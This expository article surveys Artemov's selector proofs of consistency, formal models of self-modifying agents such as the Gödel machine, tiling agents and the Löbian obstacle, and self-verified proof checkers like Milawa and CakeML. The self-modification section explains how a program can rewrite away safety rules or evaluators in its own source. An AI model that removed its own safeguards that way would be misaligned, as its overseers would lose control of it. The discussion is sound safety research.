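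Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "for every n, PA proves that its first n axioms are consistent". If it could prove "for every n, the first n axioms are consistent", Con(PA) would follow, because any contradiction would come from finitely many axioms. But to get from the first statement to the second, PA would need the reflection principle, which Löb's theorem rules out. PA also can't combine the separate consistency proofs into one, because different sets of axioms need different truth definitions, and no single definition covers them all.

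### Artemov's series of statements

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and several later papers that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. He reads consistency as an infinite series of statements C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) means that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves each C(n) by a calculation.

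The distinction arises because the axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in nonstandard models, which contain the whole numbers and additional elements larger than all of them. In some of these models Con(PA) is false, because a nonstandard element satisfies the formula for "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't encode any real text. Every C(n) is still true there. In his survey *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) therefore calls the step from "Con(PA) is unprovable" to "consistency is unprovable" a "strengthening fallacy".

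A series of statements needs its own notion of proof. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a selector proof in T as a pair:

- a selector, which is a program that takes n and builds a proof in T of the nth statement;
- a verifier, which is a proof in T that the selector always succeeds.

According to Artemov, mathematicians have long used such proofs without naming them. For example, the law that X implies "not not X" is an infinite series of sentences in Peano arithmetic, one for each sentence X. Textbooks prove it with a method that works for every X.

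For consistency, the selector takes the number of a derivation D in Peano arithmetic and proceeds as follows:

1. It joins all the lines of D with "and" into one sentence K. If a line contains a free variable x, it first puts "for every x" in front.
2. It calculates the complexity of K and chooses a truth definition that covers K.
3. It builds a proof of K, using D itself to prove each line.
4. It builds a proof of "if K, then K is true" and combines it with the proof of K to conclude that K is true.
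5. It builds a proof that 0 = 1 is not true.
6. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

None of these steps involves an open-ended search, and Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure always yields a correct proof. Grobner describes a variant that also works for ZF. His selector lists the finitely many axioms that D uses, takes the theory's proof that those axioms are consistent, and derives from it that D does not end in 0 = 1.

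The verifier in a selector proof proves that for every x, the selector's output encodes a proof of C(x). This does not establish "for every x, C(x)", which is Con(PA). For a particular number n, Peano arithmetic can then prove C(n), because it proves every sentence of the form "if m encodes a proof of A, then A" for a given m. If m does encode a proof of A, then A is provable, and if it does not, a calculation shows this. Taking this step for all x at once would again require the reflection principle.

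### The two-case objection

A much simpler selector does the same job. Take any theory T with some basic arithmetic and any number x, and check whether x encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. There are two cases:

- If it does not, T can reproduce the check, so T proves that x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.
- If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.

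The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck gave this argument on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, in the thread *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), and credited most of the technical facts to Albert Visser. Heck pointed out that it works even for Peano arithmetic with the added axiom 0 = 1. The selector then takes a proof of a contradiction and uses it to derive that this same proof is not a proof of a contradiction.

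Artemov replied in the thread that this was a misunderstanding, because his paper had discussed that notion only to reject it. Heck answered that the proof Artemov did endorse was an informal version of the same thing. In his later papers, Artemov distinguishes proving the series from proving consistency. He agrees that the two-case selector proves the series but calls its output in the second case a "fake proof", since it gives no reason why x should be free of contradictions. He argues that his own selector comes from a genuine mathematical argument about truth.

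However, the steps of Artemov's selector also work for an inconsistent theory. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom 0 = 1, and let D consist of the single line 0 = 1. Then K is 0 = 1. Since K is an axiom, T proves K and therefore proves that K is true. T also proves that 0 = 1 is not true, so the selector derives that 0 = 1 is not a line of D, although it is D's only line. The 2024 paper claims that the method works for every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains Peano arithmetic, without requiring consistency. Grobner's definition prescribes how the selector must work, but it does not exclude this theory either. The verifier is even correct, since the selector outputs valid proofs in T.

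Artemov responds to this kind of case by dividing a consistency proof into two parts: an ordinary mathematical argument, which fails if T is inconsistent, and a formal version, which shows that the argument used nothing beyond T. For the theory with 0 = 1 as an axiom, a mathematician would immediately reject the ordinary argument. Artemov adds that Gödel's side also relies on informal judgement, because we need it to recognize that Con(T) expresses consistency and that a contrived formula, such as one built on provable*, does not.

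This defence is coherent, but it means the formal proof no longer gives us a reason to trust T. The ordinary argument persuades people who already accept the axioms as true, and they can infer consistency directly, because a contradiction cannot follow from truths. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how far we trust T. Artemov sees advantages in adding no new principles to T and in having one finite certificate that an independent program can check. But such a program would also accept the certificate of an inconsistent theory.

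Gadsby, who takes no side in the dispute, proves that T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent if and only if T proves Con(T) → Con(W). When W is T itself, the condition is Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves.

### Other replies and the limits of selector proofs

Much also depends on what counts as a translation of "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that Peano arithmetic proves this statement equivalent to the series. He translates "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as Con(PA) and "every statement in the series is true" as another single sentence, then proves in Peano arithmetic that the two sentences are equivalent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove neither of them, so the result gives little support to the claim that the series is provable while Con(PA) is not.

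Another problem with the appeal to nonstandard models is that it applies to every general statement about numbers, including "this program never stops". If Peano arithmetic proves for each n that a program is still running after n steps, but does not prove that it never stops, logicians say that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the program runs forever. Artemov's reading needs either a reason to treat consistency differently or a new notion of provability for all such statements. He chooses the new notion, and *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) presents selector proofs as a sound and overlooked addition to existing proof systems. Selector proofs prove no new individual sentences, but a critic can still object that they change the meaning of "provable in Peano arithmetic".

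Chow raised a related objection on the mailing list in April 2019. If proving every instance of a series by elementary means were enough, then any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, by whatever methods, would make the conjecture provable by elementary means, because a calculation confirms each instance. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, replied that he did not hold such a general principle, and the verifier in his definition excludes such cases. Another message on the list, *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, said that results of this type were well known, since ZF proves that any finite set of its axioms has a model. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) is more favourable, concluding that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent.

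Work on selector proofs has also clarified which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem excludes. Artemov's 2026 survey calls a selector proof compact if Peano arithmetic can prove that all the proofs the selector builds use axioms from one finite set. A selector proof of the consistency of Peano arithmetic cannot be compact, because otherwise a single truth definition would cover all those proofs and Peano arithmetic would prove Con(PA), contrary to Gödel's theorem. The survey credits the underlying lemma to Gadsby.

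According to the same survey, selector proofs remove a supposed logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. A theorem prover could run the selector on each proof it finds and get a second proof, in the same theory, that the first contains no contradiction. But if the theory were inconsistent, both proofs would be worthless.

Peano arithmetic also cannot give a selector proof for the next theory in the tower, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019. By Gadsby's criterion, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that if it is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA). That stronger theory would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Selector proofs exist for some smaller extensions, such as those that add a weaker statement called slow consistency. But a program that reasons in Peano arithmetic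 cannot use a selector proof to show beforehand that adding Con(PA) to its axioms is safe.

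## Formal models of agents that approve changes to themselves

An agent that requires a proof before it accepts a change to itself runs into the limits that Gödel and Löb found. Researchers have studied these limits in mathematical models of agents with a goal, a description of themselves and a rule for deciding which changes to accept.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its software starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites.

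The proof searcher uses a set of axioms A, stored inside p. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the memory contained at the start, what the designer knows about the environment, and how rewards and running costs add up. For example, one axiom states that the number of the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps. The axioms can describe p even though they are part of it, just as a quine can print its own source code.

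The machine's utility u is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and they can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as "append axiom number n" or "apply this rule to these two lines". Every line is therefore a theorem of A, and nobody has to check it separately. Another instruction stores a candidate rewriting program, called switchprog. The machine runs switchprog when it has proved a target theorem of the form

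u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(carry on without it at time t₁),

where t₁ is still in the future. Switchprog may then replace the solver, the searcher and the axioms.

The right-hand side includes everything the unchanged machine would do later, including any better rewrite it would find. Suppose the machine would collect a reward of 100 if it never changed, and a switchprog would raise this to 110. If another hour of searching would lead to a rewrite that yields 120, the right-hand side is 120, so the target theorem for the first switchprog is false. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine carries out globally optimal.

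But the comparison is only between switching now and continuing with this particular searcher. If the searcher would never find an excellent rewrite, a mediocre one can count as optimal. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it will never prove a target theorem. This did not worry him, because he thought people would do no better in such cases. In practice, however, engineers accept many improvements without proof because they pass tests.

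As Zhang and colleagues restate it, the optimality theorem assumes that the set of axioms A is consistent, but consistency is not enough. Suppose an axiom gives the time for a multiplication as one step when the chip needs ten. The axioms may still be consistent, but the machine could prove that a rewrite saves time when it actually wastes it. The theorem needs A to be sound, and in particular true of the physical machine. The axioms cannot establish this, so a designer has to check it by examining the hardware.

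The search is also slow. Going through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof needed. Schmidhuber's searcher instead divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving more to shorter ones. This method is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. The machine may reduce it by rewriting its own searcher, but it must first use the original searcher to prove that the rewrite is beneficial.

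### A version built on the recursion theorem

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the Gödel machine from the recursion theorem. They start with a program that obtains its own source code and simulates itself for a limited number of steps. They add an evaluator, which judges the simulated run, and a modifier, which outputs an edited version of the source. The edited version then runs, so the program produces a sequence of successors (programs that an agent builds or turns itself into).

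They prove that such a sequence can reach any program text. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. The program stores one string after another as data, in order of length, until it reaches the desired text, and then outputs that text as its successor. The theorem is thus about what the program can turn into, and most of the texts it can reach are useless. The program can even replace the code that does the rewriting, by storing the new version as data, passing control to it, and then overwriting the old version.

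A safety rule in the program's own source is therefore not permanent, because some sequence of changes removes it. An evaluator that rejects such changes can itself be changed, since it is also part of the source. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unconditional protection has to come from hardware or other software that the program cannot write to. The theorem does not show that any particular system would make the changes that remove the rule.

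They also show that if the evaluator is a checker for target theorems and the modifier is Schmidhuber's proof searcher, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order. This is expected, since their design then contains the Gödel machine's main parts. The optimality theorem also applies to this program, and it still depends on the axioms.

In another theorem, which goes in the opposite direction, they claim that a self-contained program that can make any edit anywhere in its own source must contain a complete description of itself, because even an edit that changes nothing requires the program to output its whole source. That holds for programs that write out each successor as a new text. But a program can also overwrite a single place in memory and leave the rest alone, as the three-line program did when it replaced its own first line without copying the other two.

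Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. Zhang and colleagues' main conjecture is that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold", and that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts out able to simulate, evaluate and edit a complete description of itself. In a looser version, systems below the threshold stall or get worse, and systems above it keep improving. They prove neither version, and they say there is no single measure of a language model's complexity that could locate the threshold. Even under the stricter version, a system above the threshold may not improve, because improvement also depends on its evaluator and its goal.

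### The Löbian obstacle

A self-rewriting agent usually has to judge a successor that will make its own decisions. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published a draft on this problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor with the same goal and decision rule, which could then approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. Their basic agent has a goal G and a theory T, and takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.

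Suppose that agent A controls a water tank, and that G is the statement that the tank never overflows. Tonight A can hand over to a successor B, which will read tomorrow's weather data and choose a valve setting. A cannot tell which setting B will choose, but it has B's source code, and B follows A's rule. For any setting, let C be the sentence "B chooses this setting". B makes C true only if T proves C → G. Before A can hand over, it needs a proof in T that C → G holds for every setting B might choose. A could try to reason as follows:

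1. If C, then □(C → G). T can prove this from B's source code, because B acts only when it has found a proof.
2. □(C → G) → (C → G). If T proves that the setting is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, if C, then C → G, and so G.

Line 2 is an instance of the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T already proves C → G. So A gains nothing from B's rule and has to prove each setting safe directly from facts about the tank and the weather, which is the work B was supposed to do.

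A cannot even prove in T that B will never choose a dangerous setting. That would require showing that T has no proof that such a setting is safe, and a proof that any sentence is unprovable in T would also show that T is consistent.

With three valve settings, A may be able to do B's work in advance. A cannot do this if B reasons better than A or will face situations that A cannot foresee, which are common reasons for building a successor.

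The difficulty arises only for proofs that A has not seen. If B shows A a finished proof, A can check it line by line and accept the conclusion without the reflection principle. A could therefore approve B's actions one at a time, but then A has to keep running, and B cannot act without A's approval.

The Gödel machine has the same problem when a switchprog would install a new proof searcher, because the value of the switch depends on rewrites that the new searcher will approve later. But if a switchprog only speeds up the solver without changing any later decision, the machine may be able to prove that the same things will happen sooner, without assuming that later proofs are correct.

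### Successors with weaker theories

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. The theories can form a tower in which T₀ is T and each later theory consists of the one below it plus that theory's reflection principle. An agent that reasons in T₁ can prove line 2 of the argument for a successor that reasons in T₀.

An agent that starts with T₃ can approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. The agent with T₀ cannot approve a successor by this method. In general, an agent that starts with Tₙ can have n generations of successors.

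A stronger starting theory allows more generations of successors, but still only finitely many. The theory that contains all the axioms of the tower can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but the agent has to choose n at the first handover, which fixes the number of remaining generations. Extending the tower along the ordinals allows more such choices, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, as in Gentzen's proof.

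The method allows only a limited number of generations, and each successor can prove less than its parent, although people normally build successors to be more capable. The designer also has to accept the strongest theory at the beginning, and the chain of approvals provides no evidence for it.

### Parametric polymorphism

In programming, code is parametrically polymorphic if it works unchanged for data of any type. Researchers studying tiling agents borrowed the term for agents whose reasoning works at any level of a tower, so that parent and successor can use the same theory.

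One version adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number without specifying which. Call the new theory K, and write □ for "K proves". For each formula φ(x), K has the extra axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

If K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. This is weaker than the reflection principle, which would give φ(κ).

If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, K is sound whichever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the extra axioms hold automatically. Suppose that all the axioms hold when κ stands for some number k. Then everything K proves about κ is true of k, which is what the extra axioms require when κ stands for k + 1. By induction, the axioms hold for every value of κ.

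Now let A and B act only if K proves that the tank will not overflow during the next κ days. Before handing over, A reasons in K:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is above 0, then B will act only on a proof that there will be no overflow for κ days after the handover.
3. By the extra axiom, there will in fact be no overflow for κ − 1 days after the handover.
4. The day of the handover itself is safe, which A can check directly. Together this makes κ days.

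B can use the same argument for its own successor, so the number of generations has no limit. Since κ can stand for any number, the tank is in fact safe on every future day.

The drawback is that the goal must mention κ. If the goal has no time limit, such as "someone will repair the tank eventually", A can rely on B's proof only by assuming κ > 0. If A had a parent with the same goal, the parent would have to assume κ > 1, and the grandparent κ > 2. For goals like this, each agent must again use a weaker theory than its parent.

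### Vingean reflection and the procrastination paradox

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the wider problem "Vingean reflection" after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to write characters cleverer than their author. Under their criterion, an agent should have grounds to rely on its future self without predicting exactly what that self will do, because if it could predict every decision, its future self would be no cleverer than the agent is now.

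*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that the usual theory of rational decisions doesn't help here because it assumes logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent like this that knew its successor's code and inputs would also know the successor's every action. Fallenstein and Soares turned to agents that use proofs because a proof can establish that an action is good without specifying which action it is.

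*Embedded Agency* describes two opposite failures in this work. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and they put tasks off forever.

Yudkowsky illustrated the second failure, the procrastination paradox, in a note of 2013. Suppose that there is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the reflection principle for the next one. An agent has the task of pressing a button at some point, on any day it likes. Each day's agent reasons in its own theory and leaves the button to its successor whenever it can prove that someone will still press it. It then reasons as follows:

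1. My successor will only do something if its theory proves that this leads to a press.
2. It will always have such an option, because it can press the button itself.
3. Whatever its theory proves is true.
4. So if I leave the button alone today, someone will press it later.

The same argument applies every day, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that someone will. The theories are therefore unsound, but they can still be consistent, because no single day's observations rule out a press on some later day.

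Parametric polymorphism prevents an agent from putting off a button press forever if its goal is to press the button within κ days. Waiting even one day fails if κ is 0, and the formal system K does not prove that κ is above 0. The agent therefore cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button immediately. This is safe, but it also rules out sensible delays.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

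*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof of the theorem depends on condition D2. Suppose that □A means "the agent gives A a probability of at least 99%" instead of "A has a proof". If A and A → B each have a probability of 99%, the probability of B may be only 98%, so D2 fails and the proof no longer works. This removes an obstacle to an agent relying on its successor, but it does not by itself give the agent a reason to do so, and Armstrong did not construct an agent that tiles.

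*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes more. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, where a bet on a sentence with probability 0.7 costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The program sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

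The self-trust theorem is about what the program believes on day n about its own probability on a later day f(n). Let φₙ be a sentence that it considers on day n and pₙ a probability. Let Iₙ be 1 if the probability of φₙ on day f(n) is above pₙ, and 0 otherwise. (The exact version replaces this sudden jump with a short slope, so that prices can change gradually.) Let Eₙ be the program's expectation on day n, and count a sentence as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

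Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ).

If Eₙ(Iₙ) is not close to 0, we can divide by it. The theorem then means, roughly, that the program's current probability for φₙ, given that its later probability for φₙ is above 90%, is already at least 90%. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If a shortfall persisted, a trader could exploit it by buying bets on φₙ at too low a price on day n and selling them at the higher price on day f(n).

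The theorem holds only in the limit, so it does not give a day by which the shortfall will be below 1% or any other figure. It therefore offers no guarantee to an agent that must decide about a particular rewrite at a particular time. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs of such a program can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. The method is also far too slow for practical use. The theorem covers only later beliefs of the same program, so it does not show that a successor with different code, or a later version with different goals, would act well.

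### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues looked for agents that choose actions by expected utility and do not want to change how they choose. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves.

Many ordinary decision rules do not tile. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an agent that decides on its current information will refuse. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that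 pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason for a rewrite. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy that specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. For any such policy, another policy produces the same outward behaviour directly. If the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility.

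They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to rely on a later decision. Their main theorem is therefore about Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, which chooses the action for each observation separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a green or a red button twice, knowing which attempt it is on but not remembering its first choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above 2/3, it will choose red as well. It would earn more if it could rewrite itself to press green both times.

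The theorem therefore assumes that the agent expects no such coordination problem. It also assumes that a modification can force only one other choice, and that forcing a choice has the same value as simply being going to make it. The agent is certain that it will use the UDT 1.0 rule later, although it need not know what action the rule will select. The argument then takes a few steps:

1. A modification that forces a later action is worth as much as knowing that the agent will take that action anyway.
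2. This is at most as good as knowing that the agent will take the best action available at that point.
3. The agent expects its own rule to do at least that well.
4. So the modification is no better than leaving the later decision to the rule.

Step 3 requires another assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent's estimate for "whatever action turns out to be best" must be at least as high as its estimate for the actual best action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. A framework by Paul Christiano and others allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could do the necessary calculations.

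The paper presents its results as mathematical sketches. Even if completed, they would show that an agent approves of its rule, but not that the rule is good. An agent with a harmful goal or badly mistaken beliefs can satisfy all the assumptions and leave itself unchanged.

### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

One reason for doubt is that people who build self-improving systems don't use the rule that leads to the Löbian obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that working systems judge changes by benchmarks and statistical estimates instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its changes. People also revise their own methods and train their own replacements without proving that their reasoning is consistent. And a designer who believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can add that belief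 to an agent's axioms.

Fallenstein and Soares agreed that real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they considered them the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms, and they hoped the lessons would carry over. Demski and colleagues give two further reasons for this kind of work. The first is that a decision rule that recommends replacing itself with a different rule is in a sense inconsistent. The second is that an AI system with good safeguards will not stay safe for long if it has a motive to remove them. But they write that their theorems are still far from yielding practical advice.

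Tests don't solve the underlying problem either. A benchmark score is evidence about how a successor performs now, but much weaker evidence about the changes it will later approve, using its own tests, for tasks outside the benchmark. Small error rates also add up. If each approval independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that a hundred approvals are all correct is only about 37%.

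The sceptics are right that Löb's theorem does not prevent anyone from building a self-improving system, and systems that rely on tests may work well for many generations. But the theorem does rule out one attractive justification for such a system, in which the system proves once, in its own theory, that all its later proofs will be reliable. The probabilistic results do not replace that justification, since logical induction gives no guarantee for any particular day and the theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes much of the agent's confidence in its own choices. A separate program that checks each finished proof avoids the obstacle because it does not need to establish in advance that every proof is reliable, but trust in the proofs then depends on the checker and the axioms it uses.

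## Proof checkers verified in their own logic

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Many proof assistants leave all the checking to one small part, the kernel, so that an error anywhere else cannot turn a false statement into a theorem. Engineers use proof assistants to verify hardware and software, so an error in a kernel could undermine much other work.

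A kernel is itself a short program, so people can try to prove that it works, and the obvious tool for this is the proof assistant it belongs to. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, divide the job into three parts:

- The logic is sound.
- The kernel's code is faithful to the logic, so it accepts only what the rules of the logic allow.
- The runtime, which is the software that executes the code, does so correctly.

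Gödel's second theorem limits only the first part, because a proof that a logic is sound would also prove it consistent. The other two parts concern the behaviour of particular programs, and a theory can often prove such facts about its own checker. Every such proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold. It includes the kernel that checked the proof, the compiler, runtime and hardware beneath it, and the wording of the statement proved.

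### Milawa's chain of checkers

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, which he completed in 2009. According to his project page, *Milawa*, he started with a proof checker short enough for people to verify by reading it. He used it to verify a slightly stronger checker, used that one to verify the next, and continued until the last checker was a full theorem prover that could search for proofs. Davis calls Milawa "self-verifying" because he used the finished prover to find the proofs about the checkers. The prover only found these proofs, and an earlier checker had to accept each one, so the method isn't circular.

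Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, and the first 800 lines are the original checker, called level 1. It accepts only proofs that spell out every step in the basic rules of the logic, which makes them very long. The kernel therefore has a command called `switch`, which replaces the current checker with one that the user has written. The user must first prove the fidelity claim, and the current checker must accept the proof. Roughly, the claim is:

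*If the new checker accepts x as a proof of a formula P, then there is a p that the level 1 checker accepts as a proof of P.*

A new checker can thus allow shorter proofs, but no new theorems. For example, level 1 has no rule that leads directly from "P or Q" to "Q or P". It needs three lines:

1. P or Q (given).
2. Not P, or P (a basic rule).
3. Q or P (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule that "P or Q" and "not P, or R" together give "Q or R").

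Level 2 allows this as a single step. To justify the shortcut, Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of "P or Q" and adds lines 2 and 3, and he proved that level 1 always accepts the result. Level 2 adds 26 rules of this kind. Once each has a function like this, anyone could expand a level 2 proof into a level 1 proof, but the expansion isn't required.

Of the eleven levels, the middle ones add methods such as splitting a problem into cases and replacing a term with an equal one. Level 11 accepts a whole sequence of the prover's search methods as one step, so checking a proof at this level largely means running the prover.

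Verifying the finished prover directly at level 1 was impractical. In an example from Davis and Myreen, an attempt to build one moderately difficult proof at level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. At level 2, the same proof consisted of about 8.3 billion pairs, the basic unit of data in Lisp, and took almost nine hours to check. At level 11, it had 27 million pairs and took less than three minutes.

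The proof that level 2 is faithful involves 4,188 theorems and fills 1.7 gigabytes. The proofs for the whole chain contain 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and fill 8.4 gigabytes.

### Faithful, but not necessarily consistent

The fidelity claim proved in Milawa's chain is □₂P → □₁P for every P, where □₁P means that level 1 accepts a proof of P and □₂P means the same for level 2. The chain does not prove that level 1's theorems are true, which would be the reflection principle □₁P → P. Löb's theorem rules out a general proof of the reflection principle but does not affect the fidelity claim. When P is 0 = 1, the fidelity claim means that if level 1 is consistent, so is level 2.

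If level 1 were inconsistent, it would prove every formula, so any checker would be faithful to it. The whole chain could then pass verification and still accept false formulas.

Consistency is not enough either, because a consistent but unsound level 1 could prove a false fidelity claim, and the kernel would then install a checker that accepts proofs it should reject. Anyone who trusts level 2 because level 1 proved it faithful is inferring from level 1's proof that the claim is true. This inference is one instance of the reflection principle, applied from outside level 1. Davis built it into the `switch` command, so the kernel makes it without proof, and he trusted level 1 because people had read it.

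Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle for the same reason. It only requires that every theorem of the successor also be a theorem of level 1, whereas the agent with the water tank needed its successor's proofs to be true.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after a switch the kernel runs a compiled program. The kernel therefore creates both from one definition and does not let the user redefine either.

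### The proof in HOL4 and the Jitawa runtime

Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved all three parts of Milawa's correctness in a separate proof assistant, HOL4. HOL4's logic, higher-order logic (HOL), has variables for functions and sets as well as individual objects. It is stronger than Milawa's logic and can define what it means for a Milawa formula to be true, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

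Milawa's soundness proof shows that its 56 axioms are true and that its rules of inference preserve truth. The proof for the induction rule relied on Gentzen's principle that every decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends, which Matt Kaufmann and Konrad Slind had already proved in HOL4.

Definitions needed separate treatment because each one adds an axiom. A user who could define f(x) = f(x) + 1 would get f(0) = f(0) + 1, a contradiction. Milawa therefore requires a proof that each recursive function terminates on every input. Davis and Myreen proved that, whenever such a proof exists, some function satisfies the definition. They also proved that the kernel's code follows the logic, whichever checkers a user installs with `switch`.

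The runtime still had to be verified. Myreen and Davis point out in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover* that the source code of an ordinary Lisp system is 15 to 50 megabytes, far more than any kernel. They wrote a small replacement called Jitawa, which reads Lisp code, compiles it, runs it and recycles memory. The 2015 version has about 8,200 processor instructions, and HOL4 checked a proof that they do what the definition of the language requires. Jitawa takes five days to check Milawa's whole chain of proofs, about eight times as long as a fast unverified Lisp system.

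The final theorem is that, for every possible input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so the completed five-day run is needed to show that the system can actually check proofs.

The proof revealed two minor errors but no soundness bugs. A table that lists how many inputs each function takes was missing an entry, and the kernel accepted some malformed lists of parameters. Both errors also appear in Davis's dissertation, although many careful people had read the dissertation and the code. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either error.

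A sceptic could still doubt HOL4 and the software it runs on, including its unverified runtime, as well as the processor model used in the proof, the operating system, and definitions such as that of a true formula. If Milawa's kernel did accept a false theorem on Jitawa, either HOL4 had also accepted a faulty proof or one of the other assumptions had failed. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

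### HOL Light, CakeML and Candle

HOL Light is a proof assistant for the same logic as HOL4, with a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml code. The kernel treats theorems as a special type of data that only the rules of inference can create. The rest of the program can combine theorems freely, but only by using those rules can it produce a new one.

In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of this kernel. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, he proved two neighbouring theorems:

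- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an additional axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that there is an infinite type. Without it, every type can be finite, and ordinary HOL has enough infinite sets to build a universe containing all of those finite types. With the axiom, there are ever larger infinite types, such as the type of all sets of numbers, the type of all sets of those sets, and so on. Ordinary HOL has no single collection large enough to hold all of these types, so Harrison's additional axiom provides one.

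The first theorem needs no new assumption, but it applies to a weaker logic than the one people use. The second applies to the full logic, but it cannot reassure anyone who doubts HOL. Both are still useful for finding programming errors. A kernel could easily make a mistake when substituting one expression for another, such as confusing two variables with the same name. The substitution code is the same with or without the axiom of infinity, so an error there would obstruct both proofs.

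Harrison did not verify the OCaml runtime, and his model left out the rules for introducing definitions. Ramana Kumar, Myreen and two colleagues added these rules in 2014, in HOL4. Instead of OCaml, their group used CakeML, a similar programming language with a compiler that they had verified in HOL4. They ran this compiler on its own source code inside HOL4's logic, producing machine code and a proof that it behaves as the source code specifies.

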